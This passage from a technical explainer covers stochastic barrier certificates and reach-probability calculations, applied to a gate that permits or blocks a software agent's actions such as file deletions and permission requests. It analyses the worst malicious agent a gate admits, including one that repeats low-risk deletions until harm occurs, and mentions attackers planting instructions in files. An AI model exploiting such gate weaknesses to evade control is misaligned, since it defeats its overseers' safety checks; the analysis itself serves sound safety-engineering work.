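provided that $\rho+\beta\ge 1$. The proviso may look odd, since a smaller $\rho$ and $\beta$ describe a safer system. Chen and colleagues trace it to the unsafe states. The usual proof applies one formula to every state, and in an unsafe state, where the risk is already 100%, the formula has to stay at or above 1. They propose conditions that treat unsafe states separately and so give tighter bounds.

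Cosner and colleagues replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also takes into account how far the score can jump in one step and how much it varies. They use it to bound the risk that a walking robot hits an obstacle. The natural safety measure there is the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit. Ville's inequality does not apply because it requires a score that never goes negative, and any constant minus the distance is negative when the robot is far enough away. They compared the new bound with 5,000 simulated walks and found that it grew smoothly with the size of the disturbances.

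Freedman's inequality suits a robot because the robot's distance from an obstacle changes only slightly at each step, but a software agent can do all its damage in a single step. In the four-state example, the score jumps from 0.2 to 1 when harm occurs. Over 100 steps, Freedman's inequality bounds the risk of harm at 79%, while Ville's inequality bounds it at 10%.

### From certificate to gate

So far the barrier function has only described an agent whose transition probabilities are known. It can also decide which actions to allow. In state $s$, the gate lets the agent take action $a$ only if

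$$\sum_{s'}\Pr[s'\mid s,a]\,B(s')\;\le\;B(s)+\beta .$$

The left side is the expected next score if the action goes ahead. If every permitted action passes this test, any mixture of them does too, so it doesn't matter how the agent chooses among them. Under Baheri and Wei's assumption about the environment, the bound $\alpha+\beta T$ then holds for every agent behind the gate, even a malicious one.

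Control engineers build such gates for machines. The safety filter that Cosner and colleagues describe takes an ordinary controller's command and finds the nearest command that passes the test. This works for a robot's footstep, which can move a few centimetres and still serve its purpose. But a shell command usually has no similar command that is safe, so a gate for a language model agent mostly has to allow or block.

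The table below applies the scores 0.1 for R and 0.2 for W, with $\beta=0$, to four possible actions.

| State | Proposed action | Result | Expected next score | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Read a file | R | 0.100 | 0.1 | Allow |
| R | Request write permission | W | 0.200 | 0.1 | Block |
| W | Delete one file, keep the permission | H with probability 0.001, otherwise W | 0.2008 | 0.2 | Block |
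| W | Delete a folder, give the permission back | H with probability 0.02, otherwise R | 0.118 | 0.2 | Allow |

In W, the gate blocks the single-file deletion, which carries a 0.1% risk, because the agent could repeat it indefinitely, and after a few thousand repetitions harm would be nearly certain. The gate allows the agent to delete the folder and return the permission, which carries a 2% risk, because this leaves the run in a safer state, from which the remaining risk is at most 10%. The total risk is therefore at most 11.8%, less than the 20% that the score in W already allows for.

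The blocked request in R is a more serious problem, because this gate would never let the agent start work. The same scores passed the test earlier only because the original agent rarely moved from R to W and was just as likely to finish, so the average over those outcomes was 0.1. A gate checks an action after the agent has chosen it, so it can't average over the other actions the agent might have chosen. A certificate for one agent's average behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily provide a usable rule for single actions.

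One way to permit the request is to give R and W the same score. Setting both scores to 0 and $\beta$ to 0.001 permits the request and the single-file deletion, but the resulting bound is $0.001\,T$, the same as the union bound. No better bound is possible if permission is always available, since an agent could get it immediately and delete a file at every later step. A barrier function improves on the union bound for arbitrary agents only if something outside the agent's control limits its access to dangerous states. Suppose a human reviewer approves half of all requests, regardless of what happened earlier, and ends the run after a refusal. The expected next score is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, so the request passes under the original scores.

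### What the gate needs to know

To apply the test, the gate needs the scores, the current state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for the proposed action. The scores are fixed in advance. The state must include whatever affects the outcome, such as whether the agent holds a token that can delete the database. The probabilities are usually the hardest part. Reading a named file has predictable effects, but running a script may do anything the script contains.

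The gate doesn't need exact probabilities if it has a reliable upper limit on the expected next score. Errors in that limit add up over the run, just as the allowances do. If the true expected score can exceed the calculated limit by $\eta$ at each step, the bound becomes $\alpha+(\beta+\eta)T$. An error of 0.001 adds ten percentage points over 100 steps and 100 points over 1,000, which makes the bound useless. So the barrier function removes the factor of $T$ from known risks, but not from errors in predicting what an action will do.

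Sometimes no available action passes the test. Robotics papers often rule this out by definition. Cosner and colleagues, for example, define a control barrier function as one for which some command passes in every safe state, at least when there are no disturbances. If a filter still finds no acceptable command, they suggest adding a slack variable, which lets the command miss the limit by some amount, and analysing the effect on safety. In the additive version, the bound rises by at most $\varepsilon$ if the misses in a run can never total more than $\varepsilon$, but there is no bound without a cap on the total.

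Unlike a robot halfway through a step, a software agent can often stop. Baheri and Wei's gate always permits a halt, and if the halted state has a score of 0, halting passes the test from any state. That score is justified only if stopping is harmless. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the halted state then needs a score that reflects this risk. An agent that the gate keeps halting also gets no work done, however good the bound is.

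### Where the method came from

Ville proved the inequality in a 1939 thesis on the foundations of probability. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, he also introduced the kind of betting process it describes, which he simply called a martingale. The name "Ville's inequality" is recent.

Harold Kushner, an applied mathematician at Brown University, brought supermartingales into control engineering in the 1960s. Engineers already used Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like scores that fall along every path of a system and so prove that it settles down. Random disturbances can sometimes raise such a score, so Kushner required it to fall only on average. According to its abstract, *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* (1966) presents a method for bounding the probability that a score exceeds a threshold within a fixed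 time. The method covers both discrete-step and continuous processes, and the abstract lists tracking, control and reliability as its main uses.

Another of Kushner's early reports, *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, contains something close to the barrier-based gate. Kushner starts from a required limit on the probability that the score ever crosses a threshold, and works out the smallest control that achieves it. If the score $V$ starts at $V_0$ and its $n$-th power also falls on average, the probability of reaching $\lambda$ is at most $(V_0/\lambda)^n$, which for $n>1$ is much smaller than $V_0/\lambda$. The control has to be just strong enough to make the required power fall on average. Without extra control, that power may not fall. In the four-state example, the bound would drop from 10% to 1% if the squared score also fell on average, but in W its expected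 next value is 0.054, above the present 0.040.

The term "barrier certificate" came later, from work on verifying machines that combine software with continuous motion. In *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), Prajna first used a function whose zero level separates every possible path from the unsafe region. Random noise often has no hard limit, so this worst-case analysis tends to classify every noisy system as unsafe. Prajna therefore added a probabilistic version, which keeps the first three conditions above and replaces the fourth with a supermartingale requirement. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presents both versions together. The probabilistic version uses the same inequality as Kushner's work. Prajna's main addition was a practical way for a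 computer to search for the function.

The supermartingale requirement proved too strict for many systems. In 2011, Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, instead used exponential barrier functions to bound the probability of failure over a limited time. Later papers use the term $c$-martingale for a process whose expected value may rise by a constant $c$ per step, which is condition 4 with $c=\beta$. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, trace the use of this idea in discrete time to Kushner's 1967 work as well as to Steinhardt and Tedrake. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) credits Kushner with a more general limit that depends on the current state, and revives it for discrete-time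 systems.

Discrete-time versions matter most for software agents, which act in separate steps. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies the method to controllers by scaling and shifting a safety function over time so that it becomes a supermartingale. Xue and colleagues reverse the inequalities to get a lower bound on risk. In the four-state example, scores of 0.09 in R, 0.18 in W, 0 in D and 1 in H never fall on average. Since every run eventually ends in D or H, the probability of ending in H is at least 9%. The original scores gave an upper bound of 10%, so the eventual risk is between 9% and 10%.

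## Computing the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A barrier function gives an upper bound on the risk of a run. If a model has few states and we know its transition probabilities, we can calculate the risk exactly and see how far the bound is above it. The exact risk is also a barrier function, so it gives the tightest possible bound.

### Working backwards from the last step

Let the reach probability $r_k(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ enters an unsafe state within the next $k$ steps. With no steps left, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. A run in a safe state with $k$ steps left takes one step and then has $k-1$ left, so

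$$r_k(s)=\sum_{s'}\Pr[s'\mid s]\;r_{k-1}(s').$$

In unsafe states, $r_k(s)$ stays at 1. Working backwards like this, with each round using only the previous round's results, is called dynamic programming.

In the four-state example, a run with one step left has a risk of 0.02 in W (write permission) and 0 in R (read-only). With two steps left, the risk in W is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.036, and the risk in R is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Further rounds give these figures:

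| Steps left | Risk in R | Risk in W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| No limit | 9.1% | 18.2% |

With no limit on the number of steps, one more round changes nothing, so the risks satisfy two equations:

$$r(R)=0.90\,r(R)+0.05\,r(W),\qquad r(W)=0.18\,r(R)+0.80\,r(W)+0.02.$$

The equation for R gives $r(W)=2\,r(R)$. Substituting this into the equation for W gives $r(R)=1/11$ (about 9.1%) and $r(W)=2/11$ (about 18.2%). The certificate in the previous section gave 10% and 20%.

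These equations assume that the risk in D (done) is 0. The recursion guarantees this by starting from 0, but the equations alone allow any value in D, because D leads only to itself. For example, they hold with −0.1 in D, 0 in R and 0.1 in W, which would make the agent look harmless at the start. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) points out that such equations have many solutions in general. Adding any multiple of the probability of staying safe forever to one solution gives another. The true risk is the smallest solution that is never negative.

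Abate, Prandini and colleagues developed this approach for machines in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2008). A hybrid system combines continuous quantities, such as the temperature of a room, with discrete ones, such as whether the heater is on. Their case study was temperature control. They identified the starting states from which a system stays safe with at least a required probability, and used dynamic programming to find "maximally safe" control policies. An earlier paper by Amin, Abate and colleagues, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, treated safety verification as an optimal control problem, a search for the best sequence of control actions.

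### The worst agent a gate admits

The designer of a heating system chooses its controller and so wants to know the safest one. The designer of a gate may have no say over the agent behind it, so the relevant figure is the risk from the most harmful agent that the gate lets through. If $G(s)$ is the set of actions the gate allows in state $s$, this worst-case risk is

$$w_k(s)=\max_{a\in G(s)}\;\sum_{s'}\Pr[s'\mid s,a]\;w_{k-1}(s')$$

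in safe states, and 1 in unsafe ones.

The bound covers agents that remember the whole run, plan ahead or choose at random. With one step left, no agent can do worse than take the most dangerous permitted action. With two left, no agent can do worse than take the action that leads to the most dangerous last step, and so on. If the environment's response depends only on the current state and action, as Baheri and Wei assume, a malicious agent gains nothing from memory except knowing how many steps remain. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that controllers that try to stay safe can likewise achieve the best possible safety without using the history or choosing at random.

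This example uses the gate from the previous section, with the human reviewer who grants half of all permission requests and ends the run after a refusal. In W, the gate lets the agent delete a folder and give the permission back, which has a 2% risk of harm, but blocks it from deleting a single file and keeping the permission, which has a 0.1% risk.

The worst agent behind this gate requests permission whenever it can and deletes a folder each time it succeeds. With no limit on the number of steps,

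$$w(R)=0.5\,w(W),\qquad w(W)=0.02+0.98\,w(R).$$

The solution is $w(R)=1/51$, or about 2.0%, and $w(W)=2/51$, or about 3.9%. The certificate's 10% for a run starting in R was about five times the true worst case.

If the gate also allowed the single-file deletion, the worst agent would repeat it until it did harm. The long-run risk from W would be 100%. The long-run worst case from R would rise from 2% to 50%, since the reviewer grants the first request half the time, even though the single-file deletion has one-twentieth of the folder deletion's immediate risk. Over 100 steps, the worst case from R would be about 6%.

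Sometimes the danger comes from a third party, such as an attacker who plants instructions in a file. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* treats safety as a game between a controller, which tries to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region, and an adversary, which tries to stop it. Its algorithm computes the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee against the worst adversary. Applying it to a software agent would require a list of everything the attacker might do at each step.

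### The exact risk is the tightest certificate

The probability $r(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ is never negative and equals 1 in unsafe states. In every safe state, its expected value after one step equals its current value. It is therefore a barrier function with $\beta=0$, and the bound it gives is the exact risk. A one-step test need not lose accuracy if the score already accounts for the rest of the run.

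No other barrier function with $\beta=0$ has a lower score in any state. To see why, compare such a function $B$ with the risk over a growing number of steps. At zero steps, $B\ge r_0$, because $B$ is at least 1 in unsafe states and at least 0 elsewhere. If $B\ge r_k$, then in every safe state

$$B(s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[B(s')]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[r_k(s')]\;=\;r_{k+1}(s).$$

So $B$ is at least the risk over any number of steps, and hence at least $r$. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of argument when the score may rise. If the expected rise is at most $\beta$ per step, this argument gives $r_k(s)\le B(s)+\beta k$, which is the familiar bound $\alpha+\beta T$ derived without Ville's inequality.

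In the four-state example, the certificate's scores of 0.1 and 0.2 are each exactly 1.1 times the true risk.

For a fixed horizon $T$, the exact score is $r_{T-t}(s_t)$, which depends on the number of steps left, so a certificate with fixed scores and a constant allowance $\beta$ usually can't match it. For runs of ten steps starting in R, the best certificate of this kind gives a bound of 4%, while the exact risk is 2.1%. At 23 steps, the bound is 9.1% and the exact risk is 5.1%. At 100 steps the gap has almost closed, because the exact risk is close to its long-run value.

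The worst-case risks can also serve as scores for a gate. In the reviewer example, replacing the scores 0.1 and 0.2 with 1/51 and 2/51 leaves every verdict unchanged but lowers the certified risk from 10% to 2%. This is somewhat circular because the worst-case risk depends on which actions the gate allows. A designer can avoid the circularity by fixing the list of permitted actions before calculating the risks.

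The scores don't have to be exact. A designer can start with a rough estimate of the reach probability and raise or otherwise adjust it until it meets the conditions for a barrier function.

### When a certificate must exist

If a search finds no certificate, the risk may be too high, or the search may have missed one that exists. A converse theorem rules out a third possibility, that the system is safe enough but has no certificate of the required kind.

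Xue proves such a theorem for runs of unlimited length in discrete-time systems where the random disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution. A barrier function with $\beta=0$ and a starting score of at most $\delta$ exists if and only if the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $\delta$. No further assumption is needed, because the exact risk is always such a function. The result holds for any set of possible starting states. The theorem doesn't make the function easy to find, and calculating the exact risk may be just as hard.

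It is more difficult to guarantee that a run will reach a goal safely with at least a given probability. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid guarantee. It reverses the one-step test, so the score must not fall on average. The score can be at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 in unsafe states. However, an agent that reads files forever passes this test if its reading state has a score of 1, even though it never reaches its goal.

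Xue offers two ways to rule this out. The first is to assume that every run eventually reaches the goal or becomes unsafe. This is true of the four-state agent, which starts in R and finishes safely with probability 10/11. The 9% lower bound on harm in the previous section relied on the same fact. The second is to require the score to be at most $\gamma$ times its expected next value, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The score in R then can't be above 0 for the agent that reads forever. With this discount, a certificate exists whenever the true probability of reaching the goal is strictly higher than the required probability.

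The discounted result originally covered a single starting state. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) extends it to a closed and bounded set of starting states if the system's transitions are continuous and the true probability exceeds the required one by a uniform margin. The function may have sudden jumps, which makes it hard for a computer to find. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that a continuous function, and even a polynomial, is enough. This requires bounded regions, continuous dynamics, a strict margin, and noise spread out enough that it is always unlikely to fall in a very small region.

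Xue tested this on two systems with two variables each, simulating 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 starting points. In one system, the lowest observed rate of reaching the goal safely was 0.8445, and the best certificate guaranteed 0.83. In the other, the figures were 0.5815 and 0.55. The certificates were close to the simulated rates but needed polynomials of degree 16 and 18. Their quality also depended heavily on $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, no polynomial for the first system could certify 0.70, the lowest target tried.

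These refinements matter mainly for machines with continuous states. In a model with finitely many states, a score is a list of numbers, so continuity is not an issue.

### Keeping the long-run safety probability above a target

A controller can also use the reach probability directly while the system runs. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that risk can accumulate even when a controller limits it in each short interval. Looking further ahead solves this, but simulating long futures before every decision may take too long. The paper's controller is "myopic", meaning it looks only a moment ahead, but it checks the probability of staying safe over a long period.

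Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a run in state $s$ stays safe for a given time, and let $1-\delta$ be the lowest acceptable value. The original condition is for continuous time. Its equivalent for separate steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\;\ge\;F(s_t)-\kappa\,\bigl(F(s_t)-(1-\delta)\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 0.90 and $\kappa=0.5$. If the safety probability is 0.96, its expected next value may fall to 0.93. At 0.90 it may not fall at all, and at 0.86 it must rise to at least 0.88.

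Averaged over all runs, the margin by which $F$ exceeds its target of $1-\delta$ shrinks by at most a fraction $\kappa$ at each step. If this margin starts positive, it never becomes negative, so the average of $F$ stays at or above $1-\delta$. The probability that the system stays safe throughout the period starting at any time $t$ is therefore at least $1-\delta$.

Computing $F$ beforehand is the hard part. The continuous version also requires how steeply $F$ changes between neighbouring states and how that slope changes. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. If the controller is fixed, simulation can estimate $F$, and reweighting lets the designer reuse runs of one controller to evaluate another. Estimating the safety of the best possible controller requires an approximate form of dynamic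 programming. Simulated slopes can be noisy, so the 2021 paper derives a diffusion equation that the true probabilities satisfy and that can be used to smooth the estimates. Once $F$ is available, each check takes about as much computation as an ordinary barrier test. The controller being checked can be a neural network whose workings are unknown.

The 2024 paper compares this method with three others that account only for the near future. The simulated system is a point that moves along a line with random noise and is safe while its position is at least 1. It starts at 3, and its ordinary controller pulls it towards the unsafe side. The new method's target was a 90% chance of staying safe over 10 time units, or 100 simulation steps. Each estimate of $F$ used 10,000 simulated paths. To test the conditions themselves, the researchers always chose the riskiest action each method allowed. The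 new method kept the average safety probability near 0.9, while the others could not keep it high.

A second simulation added a trap. At positions of 1.5 or below, the controller had no effect and the point drifted towards the unsafe region, although positions between 1 and 1.5 still counted as safe. Write permission in the file-system example is a similar trap. The new method kept the average safety probability near 0.8, short of its 0.9 target, probably because no action can satisfy the condition inside the trap. With the other three methods, the probability fell to 0, which is not surprising because they were not designed to control long-run risk.

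The guarantee requires the condition to hold in every state, including unsafe ones, which is a serious problem when harm is irreversible. After harm, $F$ is 0 and would have to rise. This is possible for a vehicle that can return to its lane, but not for a database that is permanently lost.

Enforcing the condition only in safe states lets risk accumulate again. Suppose $F$ is 0.9 and the agent takes an action that does permanent harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise brings $F$ back to 1. The condition allows this, since the expected next value is 0.9. If no harm occurs, the condition lets $F$ fall towards 0.9 again, and the agent can then take the same risk. Setting $\kappa=0$ prevents this, because $1-F$ then becomes a barrier function with $\beta=0$. The risk of the whole run is at most $1-F(s_0)$, but the gate then blocks any action that lowers the expected value of $F$, even when $F$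 is high.

### What exact answers cost

The recursion needs a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts tracked. Baheri and Wei's sandbox tracks four yes-or-no facts, which gives at most 16 states. Twenty such facts give about a million states, which a computer can handle easily. Fifty give about $10^{15}$, and storing an eight-byte number for each would take nine petabytes. An operator who tracked whether each of 50 files had a backup would already have this many states.

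*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) notes that a system with continuous quantities has infinitely many states, so in practice one has to approximate. A common method divides each variable's range into cells, but 100 cells for each of six variables make $10^{12}$ combinations. Chen and colleagues recommend barrier certificates for large systems because these certificates avoid such exhaustive calculation.

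Longer runs are a smaller problem. The computation grows only in proportion to the horizon, because the recursion treats all runs that reach the same state as one. If the state were the full history, different runs would never reach the same state. With ten possible replies to each action, even a fixed sequence of 20 actions would have $10^{20}$ possible histories.

Software called a probabilistic model checker can do the calculation, but it needs a model that lists the states and their transition probabilities. For hybrid systems, Abate, Katoen and colleagues describe a method that first approximates the system by a finite Markov chain, a model like the four-state table, and then runs the model checker on the chain.

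A language model agent doesn't come with such a table, so someone has to choose which facts to track and estimate the probabilities, for example from logs of earlier runs. Errors in those estimates make the computed risk wrong too. In the four-state example, suppose the chance of harm from W is actually 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the chance of staying in W is 0.01 lower. The long-run risk from R then rises from 9.1% to 12.5%, above the 10% that the certificate seemed to guarantee.

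## How certificates are found and verified

For the four-state agent, finding a barrier function is easy. The unknowns are the scores of R and W and the allowance $\beta$, and the conditions are a few inequalities linear in these three numbers. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, gives the values that minimize $B(R)+\beta T$.

In a physical system with continuous quantities, the same conditions must hold at infinitely many states. Control engineers restrict the search to one family of functions, such as polynomials, and use proof methods that cover all the states at once. They usually start from an equation that gives the next state as a known function of the present one plus random noise.

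### Polynomials

Suppose a quantity $x$ starts at 0 and follows $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The system is unsafe if $x$ reaches 1 or −1. With the score $B(x)=x^2$, the expected next score is $0.25x^2+0.01$, which is at most 0.01 above the current score. So $\beta=0.01$, and the risk over ten steps is at most 10%.

The score $B(x)=x^4$ does better. Its expected next value is $0.0625x^4+0.015x^2+0.0003$. With $\beta=0.00036$, the slack in the one-step condition is

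$$B(x)+\beta-\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x]\;=\;0.9375\,(x^2-0.008)^2 .$$

A square is never negative, so the condition holds in every state, and the ten-step bound falls to 0.36%. The true risk is less than one in a trillion, so even this bound is very loose.

Sum-of-squares programming automates the search. The user supplies polynomial dynamics, polynomial inequalities that describe the safe, unsafe and starting regions, the noise distribution, and a maximum degree for $B$. The solver searches for coefficients of $B$ that make the slack in every condition a sum of squared polynomials, while minimizing $\alpha+\beta T$. If a condition only needs to hold in a region, say where $h(x)\ge 0$, the solver may first subtract $h(x)$ times another sum of squares from the slack. If the remainder is a sum of squares, the slack cannot be negative inside the region.

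The result covers every state without sampling, but the search can miss valid certificates because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. Solvers also round their numbers, so a condition can fail by a tiny amount that adds up over the run. The main obstacle is that the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in two variables and 3,003 in six.

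### Grids

Another approach uses the division into cells from the previous section, which turns the physical system back into a finite table. All states in a cell get the same score, but they behave slightly differently, so each transition probability becomes a range. In the example above, the probability that a run between 0.8 and 1 jumps past 1 at the next step ranges from about one in a billion at the lower end of the cell to three in ten million at the upper end.

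A designer can then run the backward recursion from the previous section, using the worst probabilities within the ranges at every round. Alternatively, a linear program can find one fixed set of scores that works for all probabilities in the ranges. Both methods give a bound for every state in every cell. Calculating only from the centre of each cell would be quicker but would give only an estimate, because the risk can be higher near an edge. Smaller cells narrow the ranges and tighten the bound, but they can make the table very large.

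*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) tests a toolbox that offers both polynomials and fixed scores on a grid. It accepts only normally distributed noise that is added to the next state. The more than 30 case studies had one to six variables and covered ten steps. The grid scores consistently gave better results, including a useful bound for a four-variable vehicle model on which the polynomial search failed. The toolbox handled polynomials up to degree 30, while an older tool could not go beyond degree 12. An earlier paper, *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024), reports that the grid method scales to eight dimensions.

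### Neural networks

A neural network can serve as the score even when the dynamics are not polynomial. But training only reduces violations at the states in the training set, so a condition can still fail at states between them.

Counterexample-guided synthesis finds and verifies a certificate using two programs that take turns. A learner trains the network on a finite set of states. A verifier then searches the whole region for states that violate a condition and adds them to the training set. The process ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

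One such proof uses a limit on how quickly the network's output can change. If the slack in a condition changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, then a slack of 0.1 at every grid point proves the condition everywhere. Covering a square with sides of length 2 takes at least 10,000 points, and a four-dimensional cube with the same sides takes at least 100 million. The verifier also has to bound the expected next score, which has no simple formula for a network. If that bound is too loose, a valid certificate fails the check.

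*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an acute need for scalable methods. It cites one approach that replaces the exhaustive check with a statistical guarantee derived from the training samples.

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) compared polynomials with small neural networks on four two-variable systems. The task was to prove that, with at least a required probability, a system eventually reaches a target without first becoming unsafe. The table gives the highest required probability tested for each system and how long the successful searches took.

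| System | Required probability | Polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system with strong noise | 65% | 18 seconds | Failed |
| Predator and prey populations | 90% | 5 to 6 seconds | Failed |
| Linear system | 80% | Under 1 second | 14 to 65 seconds |
| Controller with a sine term | 60% | Not applicable | 47 to 183 seconds |

Polynomials were clearly better wherever they applied. Cao and colleagues point out that the neural search may never end, that new counterexamples do not always improve the network, and that it is unclear how to tune the network so that the search succeeds.

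The exact form of the conditions also mattered. One version works only if the system has some chance of staying safe forever, and many noisy systems have none. The search found no neural network that satisfied this version on any of the four systems, even after 11 minutes on the linear one.

### How close the bounds come to the true risk

Unlike Cao and colleagues, Xue and colleagues compared their certificates for lower limits on risk with simulated runs. For a random walk over ten steps, they proved a risk of at least 48.6%, and simulation gave 52.1%. For a predator-prey model over 50 steps, they proved a risk of at least 18.0%, and a million simulated runs gave 18.6%. The predator-prey result needed a polynomial of degree 12, because at degree 8 the proven minimum was only 1.1%.

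Upper limits on risk, which a safety case needs, can loosen quickly as runs get longer. Mazouz and colleagues' 2026 benchmarks for time-dependent certificates include a system with two variables that tend to drift away from zero. A single polynomial of degree 24 bounded its risk at 33% over 5 steps and 81% over 20, and each search took about three minutes. Using a separate low-degree polynomial for each step lowered the bounds to 3% and 11%, and each search took at most 24 seconds. For a car model with four variables over ten steps, a single polynomial gave a bound of 88% and separate polynomials gave 13%, with both searches taking 12 to 13 minutes.

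The paper reports close agreement between certificates and simulations on three of its systems, but a hand calculation on its simplest system suggests that these figures need caution. In that system, $x$ grows by 5% at each step, with added noise $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.01)$, and must stay between −1 and 1. The certificate bounds the risk of leaving this range within 20 steps at 10% for any start between −0.1 and 0.1. If 0.01 is the variance, as is standard in this notation, a run that starts at 0.1 has about a 22% chance of being outside the range at step 20, so the certificate cannot be right. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the true risk is practically zero and the bound is valid but loose.

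Tools from different research groups are also hard to compare. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced simplified benchmarks for a yearly competition because some tools had not been directly comparable before.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

The methods described so far need the noise distribution to calculate the expected next score. An engineer may have only a record of past disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Data-driven methods use these samples in place of the distribution. Their guarantees involve both the probability that the system fails and the probability that the samples were misleading. Researchers call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

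Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) developed several methods of this kind in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, one of which covers runs of more than one step. Their first example is a system with two variables, which is safe while its state stays inside a circle.

1. Choose a per-step risk $\varepsilon$, an acceptable chance $c$ that the samples mislead, and a polynomial $h$ with $m$ adjustable coefficients. Here $h$ measures safety, so high values are good.
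2. Collect at least $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{c}+m\right)$ independent samples of the noise. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $c=0.001$ and the 15 coefficients of a degree-4 polynomial, this is 4,382 samples.
3. Use sum-of-squares programming to find an $h$ that is zero or negative outside the safe region. For every state in the safe region and every sampled noise value, $h$ must keep at least 99% of its value after one step.
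4. Accept the certificate if $h$ is positive somewhere. The states where it is positive form the certified region, and none of the sampled noise values can push the system out of it.

A theorem about optimization with random constraints gives the number of samples. A polynomial with only 15 adjustable coefficients that satisfies thousands of random constraints is unlikely to violate many new ones. With 99.9% confidence in the data, the probability that a new noise value can push the system out of the certified region from any state is at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The noise at each step is independent of everything before it, so a run that starts in the certified region stays there for $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which is 95.1% for five steps.

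This is the chain-rule bound again, so it also weakens over long runs. Over 100 steps, the 95.1% bound falls to 37%. Limiting total risk to 1% over 500 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00002, and therefore about 2.2 million samples. Each sample adds a constraint to the search. When Wu and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.01, computing time rose from 5 seconds to nearly 8 minutes.

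In return, the certified region is larger than under a worst-case analysis. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ it covered 65% of the safe region, compared with 45% for a method that protects against every possible noise value. The largest system tested had six variables and took under two minutes at $\varepsilon=0.1$. On some systems the method found no certificate, including a model of a jet engine for which it failed even at $\varepsilon=0.99$.

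A second method in the paper uses an ordinary barrier function and replaces the expected next score with the average over the samples plus a safety margin. In the first example, a margin of 0.01 requires more than 8.8 million samples, but the search is still fast because the average is a single constraint. The certified rise per step was 0.0107, compared with 0.0007 when the distribution was known. Nearly all of the difference comes from the margin, which would add ten percentage points to the bound over ten steps.

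In general, however, the second method's guarantee covers only one step. It gives 99.9% confidence for any state chosen in advance, but which samples are misleading may depend on the state. A run can visit any of infinitely many states, so confidence in each one separately doesn't give confidence in all of them together.

Both methods still require the engineer to know the system's equation exactly and to observe the noise separately from the state. They also require every disturbance, in the data and in deployment, to come independently from the same distribution.

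Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, fit certificates to whole runs sampled from a trained controller, without using the equation. This requires them to assume that runs sampled in training are representative of runs in deployment.

### What a software agent lacks

In all these systems the state is a list of numbers, and nearby states usually behave alike. The proofs for grids and neural networks rely on this to cover the states between the checked points. Shell commands have no similar measure of nearness. `rm -rf ~/old` deletes one folder, while `rm -rf ~ /old`, with one extra space, deletes the user's whole home directory. Describing the agent by a few yes-or-no facts avoids the problem and makes the search a linear program again, but the designer still needs the transition probabilities.

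Control engineers can often derive their certificates from physics. An equation for a drone's motion also covers positions the drone has never visited, but no equation predicts what an unfamiliar script will do or what a language model will propose next.

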